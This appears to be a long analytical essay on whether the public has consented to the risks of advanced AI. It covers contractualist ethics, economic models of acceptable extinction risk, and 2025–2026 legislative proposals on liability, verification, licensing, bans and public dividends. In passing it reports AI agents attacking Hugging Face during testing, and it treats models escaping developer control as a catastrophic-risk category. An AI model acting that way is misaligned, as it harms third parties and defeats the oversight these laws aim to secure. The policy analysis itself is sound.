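Contractualists judge a rule by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it. T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Contractualists of this kind compare complaints one person at a time, so a slight convenience to millions cannot outweigh one person's death. Applying this to risk is difficult because they must decide whether to weigh the complaint a person has before an accident or the one she would have after it.

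Road accidents kill about 40,000 Americans a year, or one person in 8,500. If we judge driving by the risk each person faces beforehand, most people could reasonably accept that small chance of death in return for a year of easy travel. If we judge it by the outcome, which philosophers call the ex post view, 40,000 people have died, and their complaints are much stronger than anyone's complaint about giving up a car. The ex post view seems to forbid driving and much else.

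Johann Frick defended the first, or ex ante, view in 2015 with an example about a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other has a 999 in 1,000 chance of protecting each child completely, and otherwise fails. Any parent would choose the second for her own child, although about a thousand children will then die. Critics object that this reasoning permits a policy under which a thousand people will die, as long as nobody knows who they will be.

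The dispute between the ex ante and ex post views matters less for extinction, because everyone would die together. Driving is almost certain to kill somebody, so the ex post view gives the victim's complaint nearly its full weight. With a 1 per cent chance of extinction, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody will have a complaint. If an ex post contractualist multiplies the complaint by the chance that anyone will have it, the result is 1 per cent of a death, the same as on the ex ante view. The question on both views is then whether each person could reasonably refuse a 1 per cent chance of dying in return for her share of the benefits. A healthy twenty-year-old and a patient with a few months to live might well answer differently. Neither view gives any weight to people who would never be born.

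### Using the products and electing the government

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a person tacitly consents to a government merely by travelling on its roads. David Hume replied in 1748 that, by the same logic, a man who wakes up on a ship at sea consents to the captain's rule by not jumping overboard.

A chatbot user can close his account, but he cannot escape the risk. He is like the passenger in Hume's "Of the Original Contract", who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. The user also agreed only to the terms of service for one product, which don't cover whether the company may endanger his neighbours with the next. Several billion people have never used AI, so nobody can claim that they consented by using it.

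Tacit consent is also a poor fit for AI in government. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) tested AI governance against explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent, as understood by five theorists from Hobbes to Nozick. It found too little participation, accountability and freedom from coercion, and concluded that no single theory offers a complete solution.

Elections are a stronger basis for claiming consent, because voters who dislike what AI companies do can choose legislators who promise to stop them. Congress debated the Price-Anderson Act before passing it and has renewed it repeatedly, so Americans have had many chances to object to the terms on which they live near reactors. Congress has held no comparable vote on training the most powerful AI systems. A legislature that does nothing may have decided to permit an activity, or may not have considered it.

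The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argued in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that a real decision would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood it. He wrote that neither condition had been met. The US Congress has since begun to debate serious restrictions. But even an American election that met both conditions would leave out about 96 per cent of the people at risk, because they live in other countries.

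Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?*, a column by Steven Boykey Sidley after the February 2026 AI summit in Delhi, calls for a public vote. Sidley quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion without asking them. Sidley admits he does not know what to put on the ballot. A question about "advanced AI" would combine medical research with autonomous weapons, and a yes vote would not show how much risk the voters had accepted.

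### What a rational person would accept

If nobody has asked the public, one can still ask what a rational person would say. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, gave the most influential answer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who can run an AI that raises everyone's consumption by a rate g each year and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT). The planner chooses T to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by the wellbeing, u, that people get from their consumption:

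e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

In Jones's model, a planner keeps using AI as long as the growth rate divided by the annual extinction risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' choices about small risks imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so the value today is roughly six. Jones supposes that AI brings 10 per cent growth. At an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, the ratio is ten and the planner starts using AI, but at 2 per cent it is five and the planner never starts. Jones says that he made up both risk figures for illustration.

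As people grow richer, their lives become more valuable to them relative to extra income, so the planner eventually stops. When that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a risk aversion of 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. With a risk aversion of 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. In units where an American's life today scores 6, a life with ten times the consumption scores 6.9, and one with infinite consumption scores 7.

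In Jones's second model, the whole extinction risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the results of both models.

| Risk aversion | Years the AI runs at 1% annual risk | Total extinction risk over those years | One-off risk worth taking for 10% growth | For infinite consumption | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
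|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (about 1 in the second model) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With log utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity to make people 55 times richer if humanity survives. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner stops taking the risk once consumption has risen by 57 per cent. The results in the last column differ again because longer lives lose value more slowly than extra income does. If AI halved the death rate, even a cautious planner would accept a risk of more than one in four.

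Growiec and Prettner (2025) find a more extreme version of the same split in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year and that people discount the future at 3 per cent. With log utility, their planner accepts a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner accepts a chance of about one in 100,000.

The second figure deserves little weight. Their results fit only if people already consume about 47,000 times the amount at which the model treats life as no better than death. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Anyone who valued life that highly would avoid even everyday risks such as crossing a road. Their finding that people should give up a lot of consumption for safety is more robust, because it holds even with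 log utility. The planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction, and growth of 30 per cent a year would make up that loss in about seven years.

Neither model yields one answer that every rational person would give. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth, so they should accept larger gambles than rich people. His planner also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risk.

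### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that refusing to build superintelligence is also a gamble with people's lives. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, mostly of diseases and ageing that such a system might cure. He likens humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

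His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below about 97 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years to the original 40, x would have to be below 33 per cent.

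Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the danger while people wait. About one person in 40 dies each year of delay, so waiting pays only if the danger falls fast enough. His formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk shrinks by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

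In Bostrom's model, if safety research achieves almost nothing, the best choice is to launch the AI immediately despite a 50% chance of extinction, because people would die during a delay that adds little safety. The best wait is longer when he discounts future years or assumes that an extra decade matters less to someone who already has centuries. In his fuller models, the best course is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system.

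These results count only people now alive, and Bostrom draws no policy conclusions from them. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not argue that counting only the living is the correct moral stance, only that it may be one part of a more plausible view. For anyone who also cares about later generations, the possible loss of their future would be a strong reason against haste.

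An average also leaves out how gains and losses are distributed. *Bostrom's Footnote 21 seems innocuous*, a comment thread on the paper, discusses his remark that the risk can be read as the share of humanity that dies. A launch that certainly killed 97 per cent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. A commenter replies that the simple model ignores distribution and was never meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick objected in general to adding up gains and losses across people. He held that one person's gain cannot justify sacrificing another, because each has only her own life.

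Bostrom's comparison to surgery works against him on consent. In 1914 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a surgeon who operates on a competent adult without consent commits an assault, and he made no exception for operations that a sensible patient would choose. Doctors rely on what a patient would have wanted when she is unconscious and cannot be asked. Nozick likewise allowed people to act first and compensate others later mainly where asking was impracticable. Asking eight billion people is difficult, but unlike an unconscious patient, they are able to answer.

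### A veto for everyone

Häggström argues against the companies by comparing them to a taxi driver. You and your two closest relatives are in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. The head of an AI company about to release a powerful system may offer much larger benefits, but he is risking the lives of everyone on Earth, he does not know the odds, and unlike the driver, he has not asked for consent. Häggström thinks each of these last three differences strengthens the duty to hold back.

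Häggström does not demand zero risk, and would not object to a chance of one in 10³⁰. But he puts the present risk well above 10 per cent and says that developers must prove that the risk is small before they release a system. He also warns against setting an acceptable risk for each release. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once said that he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI development as a whole. If companies took a 2 per cent chance with every new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Häggström concludes that building ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees of safety is morally impermissible. Someone could share his ethics but reject this conclusion if they thought the risk was negligible, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect it may be.

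Following Hansson, Häggström accepts that individual consent cannot be the standard, because a veto for every affected person would in effect prohibit all large projects, while anything weaker leaves some people unable to opt out and so is not informed consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he objects that the timing paper never mentions consent. He asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

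If building transformative AI requires everyone's consent because it affects everyone, so does a worldwide ban. Some people would refuse a ban, such as a patient who expects to die within five years and sees AI as her only hope. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from moving quickly. Requiring unanimous consent for both building and banning would rule out both and leave the outcome to whoever is already acting.

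On Nozick's view of rights, the two refusals are not equal. The patient has a right not to be endangered by others, but no right to have someone build a machine to cure her. A company that stops therefore needs nobody's permission, though a government that forces it to stop needs a justification, such as protecting the people the company endangers. A pause also has option value, because people can reverse it if safety research succeeds. Bostrom would answer that deaths during the pause cannot be reversed, and that a temporary ban might become permanent. His objection is a good reason to set a date for reviewing a ban, but it does not entitle the patient, or a company acting in her name, to risk the lives of people who would refuse that risk.

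Häggström's majority rule avoids the deadlock, but a majority could still accept a risk of death on behalf of everyone else. Hansson's condition would protect the minority somewhat better, since the majority would also have to give it a fair share of the benefits. No institution can currently hold such a vote. The United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based, have only about a fifth of the world's people.

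## Political settlements that could replace the old acceptance

No institution can ask everyone in the world whether to build transformative AI, so governments have to act on something less than universal consent. Any arrangement they choose, including doing nothing, determines who authorises the risk, who bears the loss, who shares the gain, and who can stop the activity. Under the old default, the company decided, courts made it pay for the harm they could trace to it, its customers and shareholders gained, and usually nobody could step in before the first injury. The table compares five alternatives on these four points, all put forward by politicians, companies and campaigners in 2025 and 2026.

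| Settlement | Who authorises the risk | Who bears the loss | Who shares the gain | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | The developer | The developer up to what it owns, then the victims | Shareholders and customers | The developer, or a court after an injury |
| Protection for verified safety | The developer, with a private verifier's approval | Victims, wherever the protection applies | Shareholders and customers | Nobody new, though a verifier can refuse a certificate |
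| Prior authorisation | A government agency | Depends on the liability rules beside it | Shareholders and customers | The agency, sometimes only through a judge |
| Collective refusal | The public, by some process still to be designed | People who would have gained from an earlier launch | Nobody until the public agrees | Governments acting together |
| A public share | The developer, or the state if it owns the developer | Victims, some of them paid in advance | Citizens of the country that takes the share | Whoever controls the votes |

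### Liability alone

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies. Pringle (2026), in *Scott Bessent*, reports that on CNBC Bessent imagined a laboratory that warns of a 10 per cent chance of extinction and then asks the government to take on its liability. He called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people". He also said the laboratories could slow down any time they wanted.

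*Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival companies could discuss safety without breaking competition law. The waiver would not affect an injured person's right to sue, but Treasury Secretary Bessent saw it as a step towards regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that it would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system" if companies demanded their preferred rules before slowing down a technology they themselves called deadly. OpenAI's policy chief said the companies didn't need a waiver.

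OpenAI had come closer to asking for a shield. Wright notes that it supported an Illinois bill to protect developers from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The bill would protect only developers that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Bessent's charge was unfair to Amodei but had some basis in OpenAI's support for the bill.

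Relying on liability has advantages. Officials do not have to foresee how a model will fail, and established companies have no licensing system to use against newcomers. Legislators can also strengthen liability without making developers get permission to launch. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft statute that would reinforce the common law, make developers more open about their systems, and set a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's October 2026 draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

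Bessent's example shows the weakness of this position. If the 10 per cent risk is real and the worst happens, nobody will be left to sue. A laboratory also cannot slow down as easily as he suggested. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, and one that agrees a pause with them risks an antitrust case. Wright quotes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the waiver. An administration that opposes both safety rules and joint restraint leaves each company to hold back alone, when doing so puts it at the greatest disadvantage. A bipartisan bill, the CATS Act, would ease part of this problem by letting companies share safety information. Office of Sen. Banks (2026) lists Google among the bill's supporters.

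Besides lawsuits, the administration has used a June 2026 executive order to set up a voluntary government review of models before release. The leading companies later signed a non-binding accord that endorsed independent audits, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. According to Pringle, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), five Democratic senators complain that officials judge models unpredictably and by opaque standards. Officials thus already influence which models reach the public, but no statute limits the reasons they can act on.

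Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, which relies on an unnamed official's account of a closed meeting, says that in November the Force urged federal agencies to limit for 12 months the regulatory liability of developers that voluntarily report critical incidents. A month earlier the Force had threatened consequences for developers that did not report, but officials came to think that the threat of enforcement discouraged companies from sharing information. The request covers only penalties from agencies. Victims could still sue, so it is not the shield that Bessent refused. It may achieve less than the Force hopes, because a company that reports an incident still gives evidence to its victims' lawyers.

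Bessent wants developers to answer to victims and would rather not have officials who can stop a model. The European Union made nearly the opposite choice. Its AI Act obliges makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the largest risks, and lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a model. But in February 2025 the Commission gave up on an AI liability directive it had proposed in 2022, because it saw no prospect of agreement. That directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, if a victim proved a relevant breach of duty, presume that the breach caused the harm. European victims now depend on national negligence law and on a revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The revised directive covers software and needs no proof of fault, but it does not cover purely financial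 loss.

If courts or legislators settled who pays when AI agents cause damage, liability alone could restore the old assurance of redress for scattered, limited harms. It cannot do so for losses larger than the developer can pay, and it leaves innovator autonomy unchanged.

### Protection in return for verified safety

Another proposal would give developers protection from lawsuits in return for safety work. In 2025 the California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, under which the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI systems. In the original version, a developer could have defended itself against claims for personal injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified at the time of the harm. The bill stalled in the state senate and never became law.

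California passed a different law that year, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't shield developers from lawsuits or let anyone block a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi expects how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state. Connecticut's pilot scheme is closer to the idea behind SB 813, since it will let a developer show a court that its system passed a private check.

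How much the victim gives up depends on the legal weight of the certificate. Suppose a certified model gives a hospital the wrong drug dose and a patient is injured. If the certificate is only evidence, as in Connecticut, the jury weighs it with the other evidence. If it creates a presumption that the developer took care, the patient has to prove that the developer didn't. If it is a complete defence, she loses even when the developer knew of a fault that the verifier had missed, unless the statute makes an exception.

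Supporters argue that private verifiers can change their tests much faster than a legislature can change a law. The protection also gives developers a reason to let outsiders examine their systems and to pay for it. An independent check would come before any harm, and officials would not control release, which matters to people who fear both reckless companies and politicians with a veto.

The main objection is that the companies would choose and pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage bonds they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects the same problem with AI auditors who don't need a licence, predicting that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted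 in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

A government can reduce this danger by licensing the verifiers. The July 2026 version of the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill, would require verifiers to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. Credit-rating agencies faced no comparable penalty for their mistakes.

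Even good verifiers would need good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, which also relies on third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks. It concludes that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on methods that do not yet exist. If legislators grant liability protection before the tests exist, victims will lose part of their claims in return for very little.

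Strong protection from liability can also remove a developer's reason to do more than the verifier demands. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion accident, and a repair that the verifier doesn't require would halve that chance for $2 million. Without protection, the developer makes the repair because it cuts its expected liability from $10 million to $5 million. With a complete defence, the developer would pay for the repair without reducing its liability, so it would have no financial reason to make it.

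Workers' compensation also limited the right to sue, but it paid injured workers in return. SB 813 would have offered injured people no such payment, only the possibility that certified models might injure fewer people. Legislators could add a compensation fund, as they did for childhood vaccines. Without one, verification may make harm less likely, but it makes redress harder to get for the people who are still harmed.

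### Prior authorisation

In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI 2026). The signatories wanted compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies". They argued that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

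By early December, Congress had three serious bills that went in this direction. Hashim and colleagues describe a design common to the bills, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the evaluation of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. The bills differ in how much a developer must prove before release. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, which Politico published in October.

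| Proposal | What the government could block | Who examines the models | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Dangerous models, though it would set no binding safety standards | Independent verifiers | Remain in force |
| MONITOR Act | Any advanced model that lacks approval | Independent verifiers | Remain in force |
| SAFE AI Act | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous, and AI development that breaks limits on its pace | Government staff inside the companies | Remain in force |
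| Anthropic's draft | A model that a judge finds poses an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Private evaluators who certify themselves | Mostly overridden |

The FRONTIER Act began as a trade between the parties. LawAI recounts that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws. Lori Trahan agreed, in part because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Their July bill offered federal oversight in return for overriding state laws. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a September Senate draft offered a similar exchange.

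Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, comes closest to drug approval, because a developer could not release an advanced model without government approval. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect turn the administration's current informal practice into law. A licence with published criteria would also address the complaint that officials now judge models by opaque standards.

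Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have proposed the most far-reaching settlement, the SAFE AI Act. Under their discussion draft, government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and again before release. Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Regulators could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require people to oversee the work, which would allow them to forbid fully automated AI research. The bill combines prior authorisation with liability by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties for violations and describes the bill as a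 minimum that states may exceed.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model much sooner. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the Act's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast.

A legal power to stop a model also needs a technical means of doing so. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the government could then order a shutdown. Such a switch works only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Once the developer has published the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, so a regulator's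 last chance to prevent the harm is before publication.

### Anthropic's draft and the figure of 50

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic would also let the government block a dangerous model, but only through a court. Independent evaluators, whom the company may pay, examine its models and have 72 hours to report a catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department. The department then has to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. No other federal agency may suspend the model.

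Hashim argues that this might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the judge would not have to consider the harm of not blocking it. State courts and legislatures could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws.

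There is a reasonable argument for involving a judge, because an administration that can block any model could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. The senators' complaint about unpredictable oversight suggests that this worry has some basis, and Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch". But a court could check for abuse without repeating the whole inquiry. American judges usually ask whether an agency had good reasons and followed the proper procedure. Congress could adopt that test here and let an emergency order stand until the judge had ruled.

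The threshold of 50 casualties drew more ridicule than the procedure. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics accused Anthropic of letting companies dictate acceptable body counts, and TechSpot joked that 49 deaths and $999 million of damage apparently aren't a problem. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, sensibly replies that a threshold for blocking a release doesn't declare smaller harms acceptable. Ordinary courts would still deal with those. Anthropic didn't invent the figures, since California's SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act use nearly the same ones. Neely is more troubled that the regulated company wrote the test.

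Fixed thresholds have other weaknesses. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would count only casualties from a single incident, so an attack that injured 51 people would be a catastrophic risk but a chatbot's contribution to 500 separate suicides would not. This is close to the old division of labour, in which courts dealt with diffuse harm and the state licensed activities that could kill many people at once. That division works as long as people hurt in separate events can recover damages.

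The figure of 50 also sets the size of the harm but not its probability. Suppose one model has a 10 per cent chance of helping to kill 60 people next month, and another has a 0.1 per cent chance of helping to kill a million people at some unknown date. The expected deaths are 6 for the first and 1,000 for the second, but the first danger is easier to describe as imminent. A statute could avoid this problem by adopting the rule Germany's Constitutional Court used in the collider case, under which the required probability falls as the possible harm grows.

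The July text of the FRONTIER Act accounts for probability another way. A developer has done enough about catastrophic risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of both. At the regulators' figure of $13 million per life, the death of eight billion people would be a loss of $104 quadrillion. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it would therefore need benefits worth $104 billion, and one with a 1-in-1,000 chance would need $104 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The test is demanding if verifiers count extinction at full value, but the text does not specify how to value it. The test also compares totals, regardless of who gains and who is at risk, so a developer could pass without offering anything to a farmer in Kenya.

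The July text would also miss some companies. A verifier would assess only developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the previous three years. These limits would spare small companies the expense, which weakens the objection that regulation would entrench the leading companies. But an independent laboratory that raised $20 billion from investors, spent it on training and sold nothing would not be assessed. Nor would it have to publish a safety plan, because that duty applies only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue. Regulators could raise these limits but could not lower them.

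Prior authorisation has drawbacks even when the regulator is honest. Officials may take too long over a model that would save lives, because they are more likely to be blamed for a disaster than for a delay. Evaluators who worked inside the company during development, as the SAFE AI Act's sponsors propose, could shorten the wait because they would already know the system. A regulator that depended on the industry for its expertise might come to adopt the industry's view of the risk. The FRONTIER Act's rules on funding and independence apply to the verifiers, but the officials who supervise them will often come from AI companies or hope to join one.

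Prior authorisation, like the licensing of reactors and airliners, aims to limit harm and leaves redress to other laws. It also moves the decision from a company to officials whom American voters, at least, can influence.

### Refusal until the public agrees

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and controllably. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the Trump ally Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people have since signed.

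The Statement's second condition is unusual because it would make even a safe system wait for public support. A regulator licensing a reactor asks whether it is safe enough, but seldom has to ask whether the public wants it. The Statement comes closer than any of the bills to the view that people have a right not to be put at risk without their agreement, and it preserves the option value of waiting. It would not restrict existing chatbots, medical AI or other narrower systems.

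AI company employees have made a more limited request. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, backed the July 2026 statement Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. They did not call for a ban or make progress depend on public consent. In response, Whitesides and his co-sponsors proposed the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, under which a federal centre would track how far AI systems can develop their successors.

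The Statement has no procedure for deciding when the public agrees. A poll would be cheap, but answers change with the wording of the question. A national referendum would have more authority, and it can stop even a finished project. In 1978, 50.5 per cent of Austrian voters rejected starting up a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf on the Danube, and the plant has never run. Austrians lost the money they had spent on it, but they accepted the result, and parliament banned nuclear power within weeks.

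Zwentendorf also shows the limits of one country refusing a technology alone. Austria had no working power reactor in 1986, yet fallout from Chernobyl made it one of the most contaminated countries in western Europe. An American ban would likewise not protect Americans from a dangerous system built elsewhere. Emergent reports Bessent's claim that Chinese models powered an attack on refrigeration systems and a blood bank in France. If he is right, Chinese models have already caused harm abroad.

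Competition with China is the most common argument against a ban, but its strength depends on how likely China is to go ahead. In the earlier example of a project that might be dangerous, going ahead was worth 4 on average and waiting was worth 8.1. Suppose a rival might launch the same project during the wait. If the project is safe, the rival's success is worth only 5 to the country that waited, and if it is dangerous, the loss is still 50. A launch by the rival is therefore worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 50, or −0.5, on average to the country that waited. Waiting is still better than going ahead if the rival's chance of launching is below about 48 per cent. An imperfect agreement with the rival can therefore be worthwhile, as long as it makes a launch fairly unlikely.

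Britain is trying to start a weaker agreement of this kind. On 30 November, Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants members to adopt a Manchester Compact covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the Compact could include the governments of nearly all the leading developers.

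The Compact only partly resembles the Statement. Governments that promised to keep AI under human control would have to stop developers from building systems nobody could control, but they could allow superintelligence without asking their citizens. The promise would not cover misuse, because an AI system directed by a terrorist is still under human control. Principles also have little effect until governments pass laws to enforce them, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

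Bostrom's objection about delay applies here too, because neither the Statement nor the Compact offers anything to people who would die while waiting for a cure. A campaigner could reply that governments should use the time to fund narrower medical AI, which the Statement would permit. That would prevent some of the deaths but probably not all.

While a collective refusal lasts, no company may take the risk for which redress would be impossible, and ordinary liability can deal with the harm from everything else. The refusal does not restore the conditions of the old bargain. It also has two problems: some governments would have to enforce it on others, and nobody has yet designed the public decision that would end it.

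### A public share of the gains

Even a well-regulated AI industry could leave most of the gains with a few shareholders, and several proposals would give the public a share. In October 2025, Democratic staff working under Bernie Sanders on a Senate committee proposed a tax on automation and a rule that large companies give at least a fifth of their stock to their workers. That month Anthropic published a list of policy ideas for a fast-changing economy, including sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) with stakes in AI. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposes a public wealth fund to give every American a stake in AI-driven growth.

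Alaska already offers a model. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and the 2025 dividend was $1,000. The federal government showed that it can take shares in a technology company when it acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but citizens receive no dividend from that stake.

The best argument for a public share in AI companies concerns lost work. Courts don't compensate displaced workers, and as machines replaced workers, revenue from wage taxes would shrink while income from AI companies would grow. A share would also meet part of Sven Ove Hansson's condition for imposing a risk, that the gains reach the people who bear the risk.

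It is harder to say whether a dividend can compensate people for a risk of death. Unlike damages, a dividend can reach people before the disaster, while they are alive to spend it. American regulators value a life at $13 million, which implies that people want about $13 a year to accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death. The table uses that rate to calculate how large the dividend would have to be under three estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, spreading the risk evenly over the years.

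| Estimate of extinction risk | Risk per year | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled forecasters in 2023: 0.38 per cent by 2100 | About 50 in a million | $650 |
| Median AI expert in 2023: 3 per cent by 2100 | About 390 in a million | $5,000 |
| 10 per cent within a decade | About 10,000 in a million | $130,000 |

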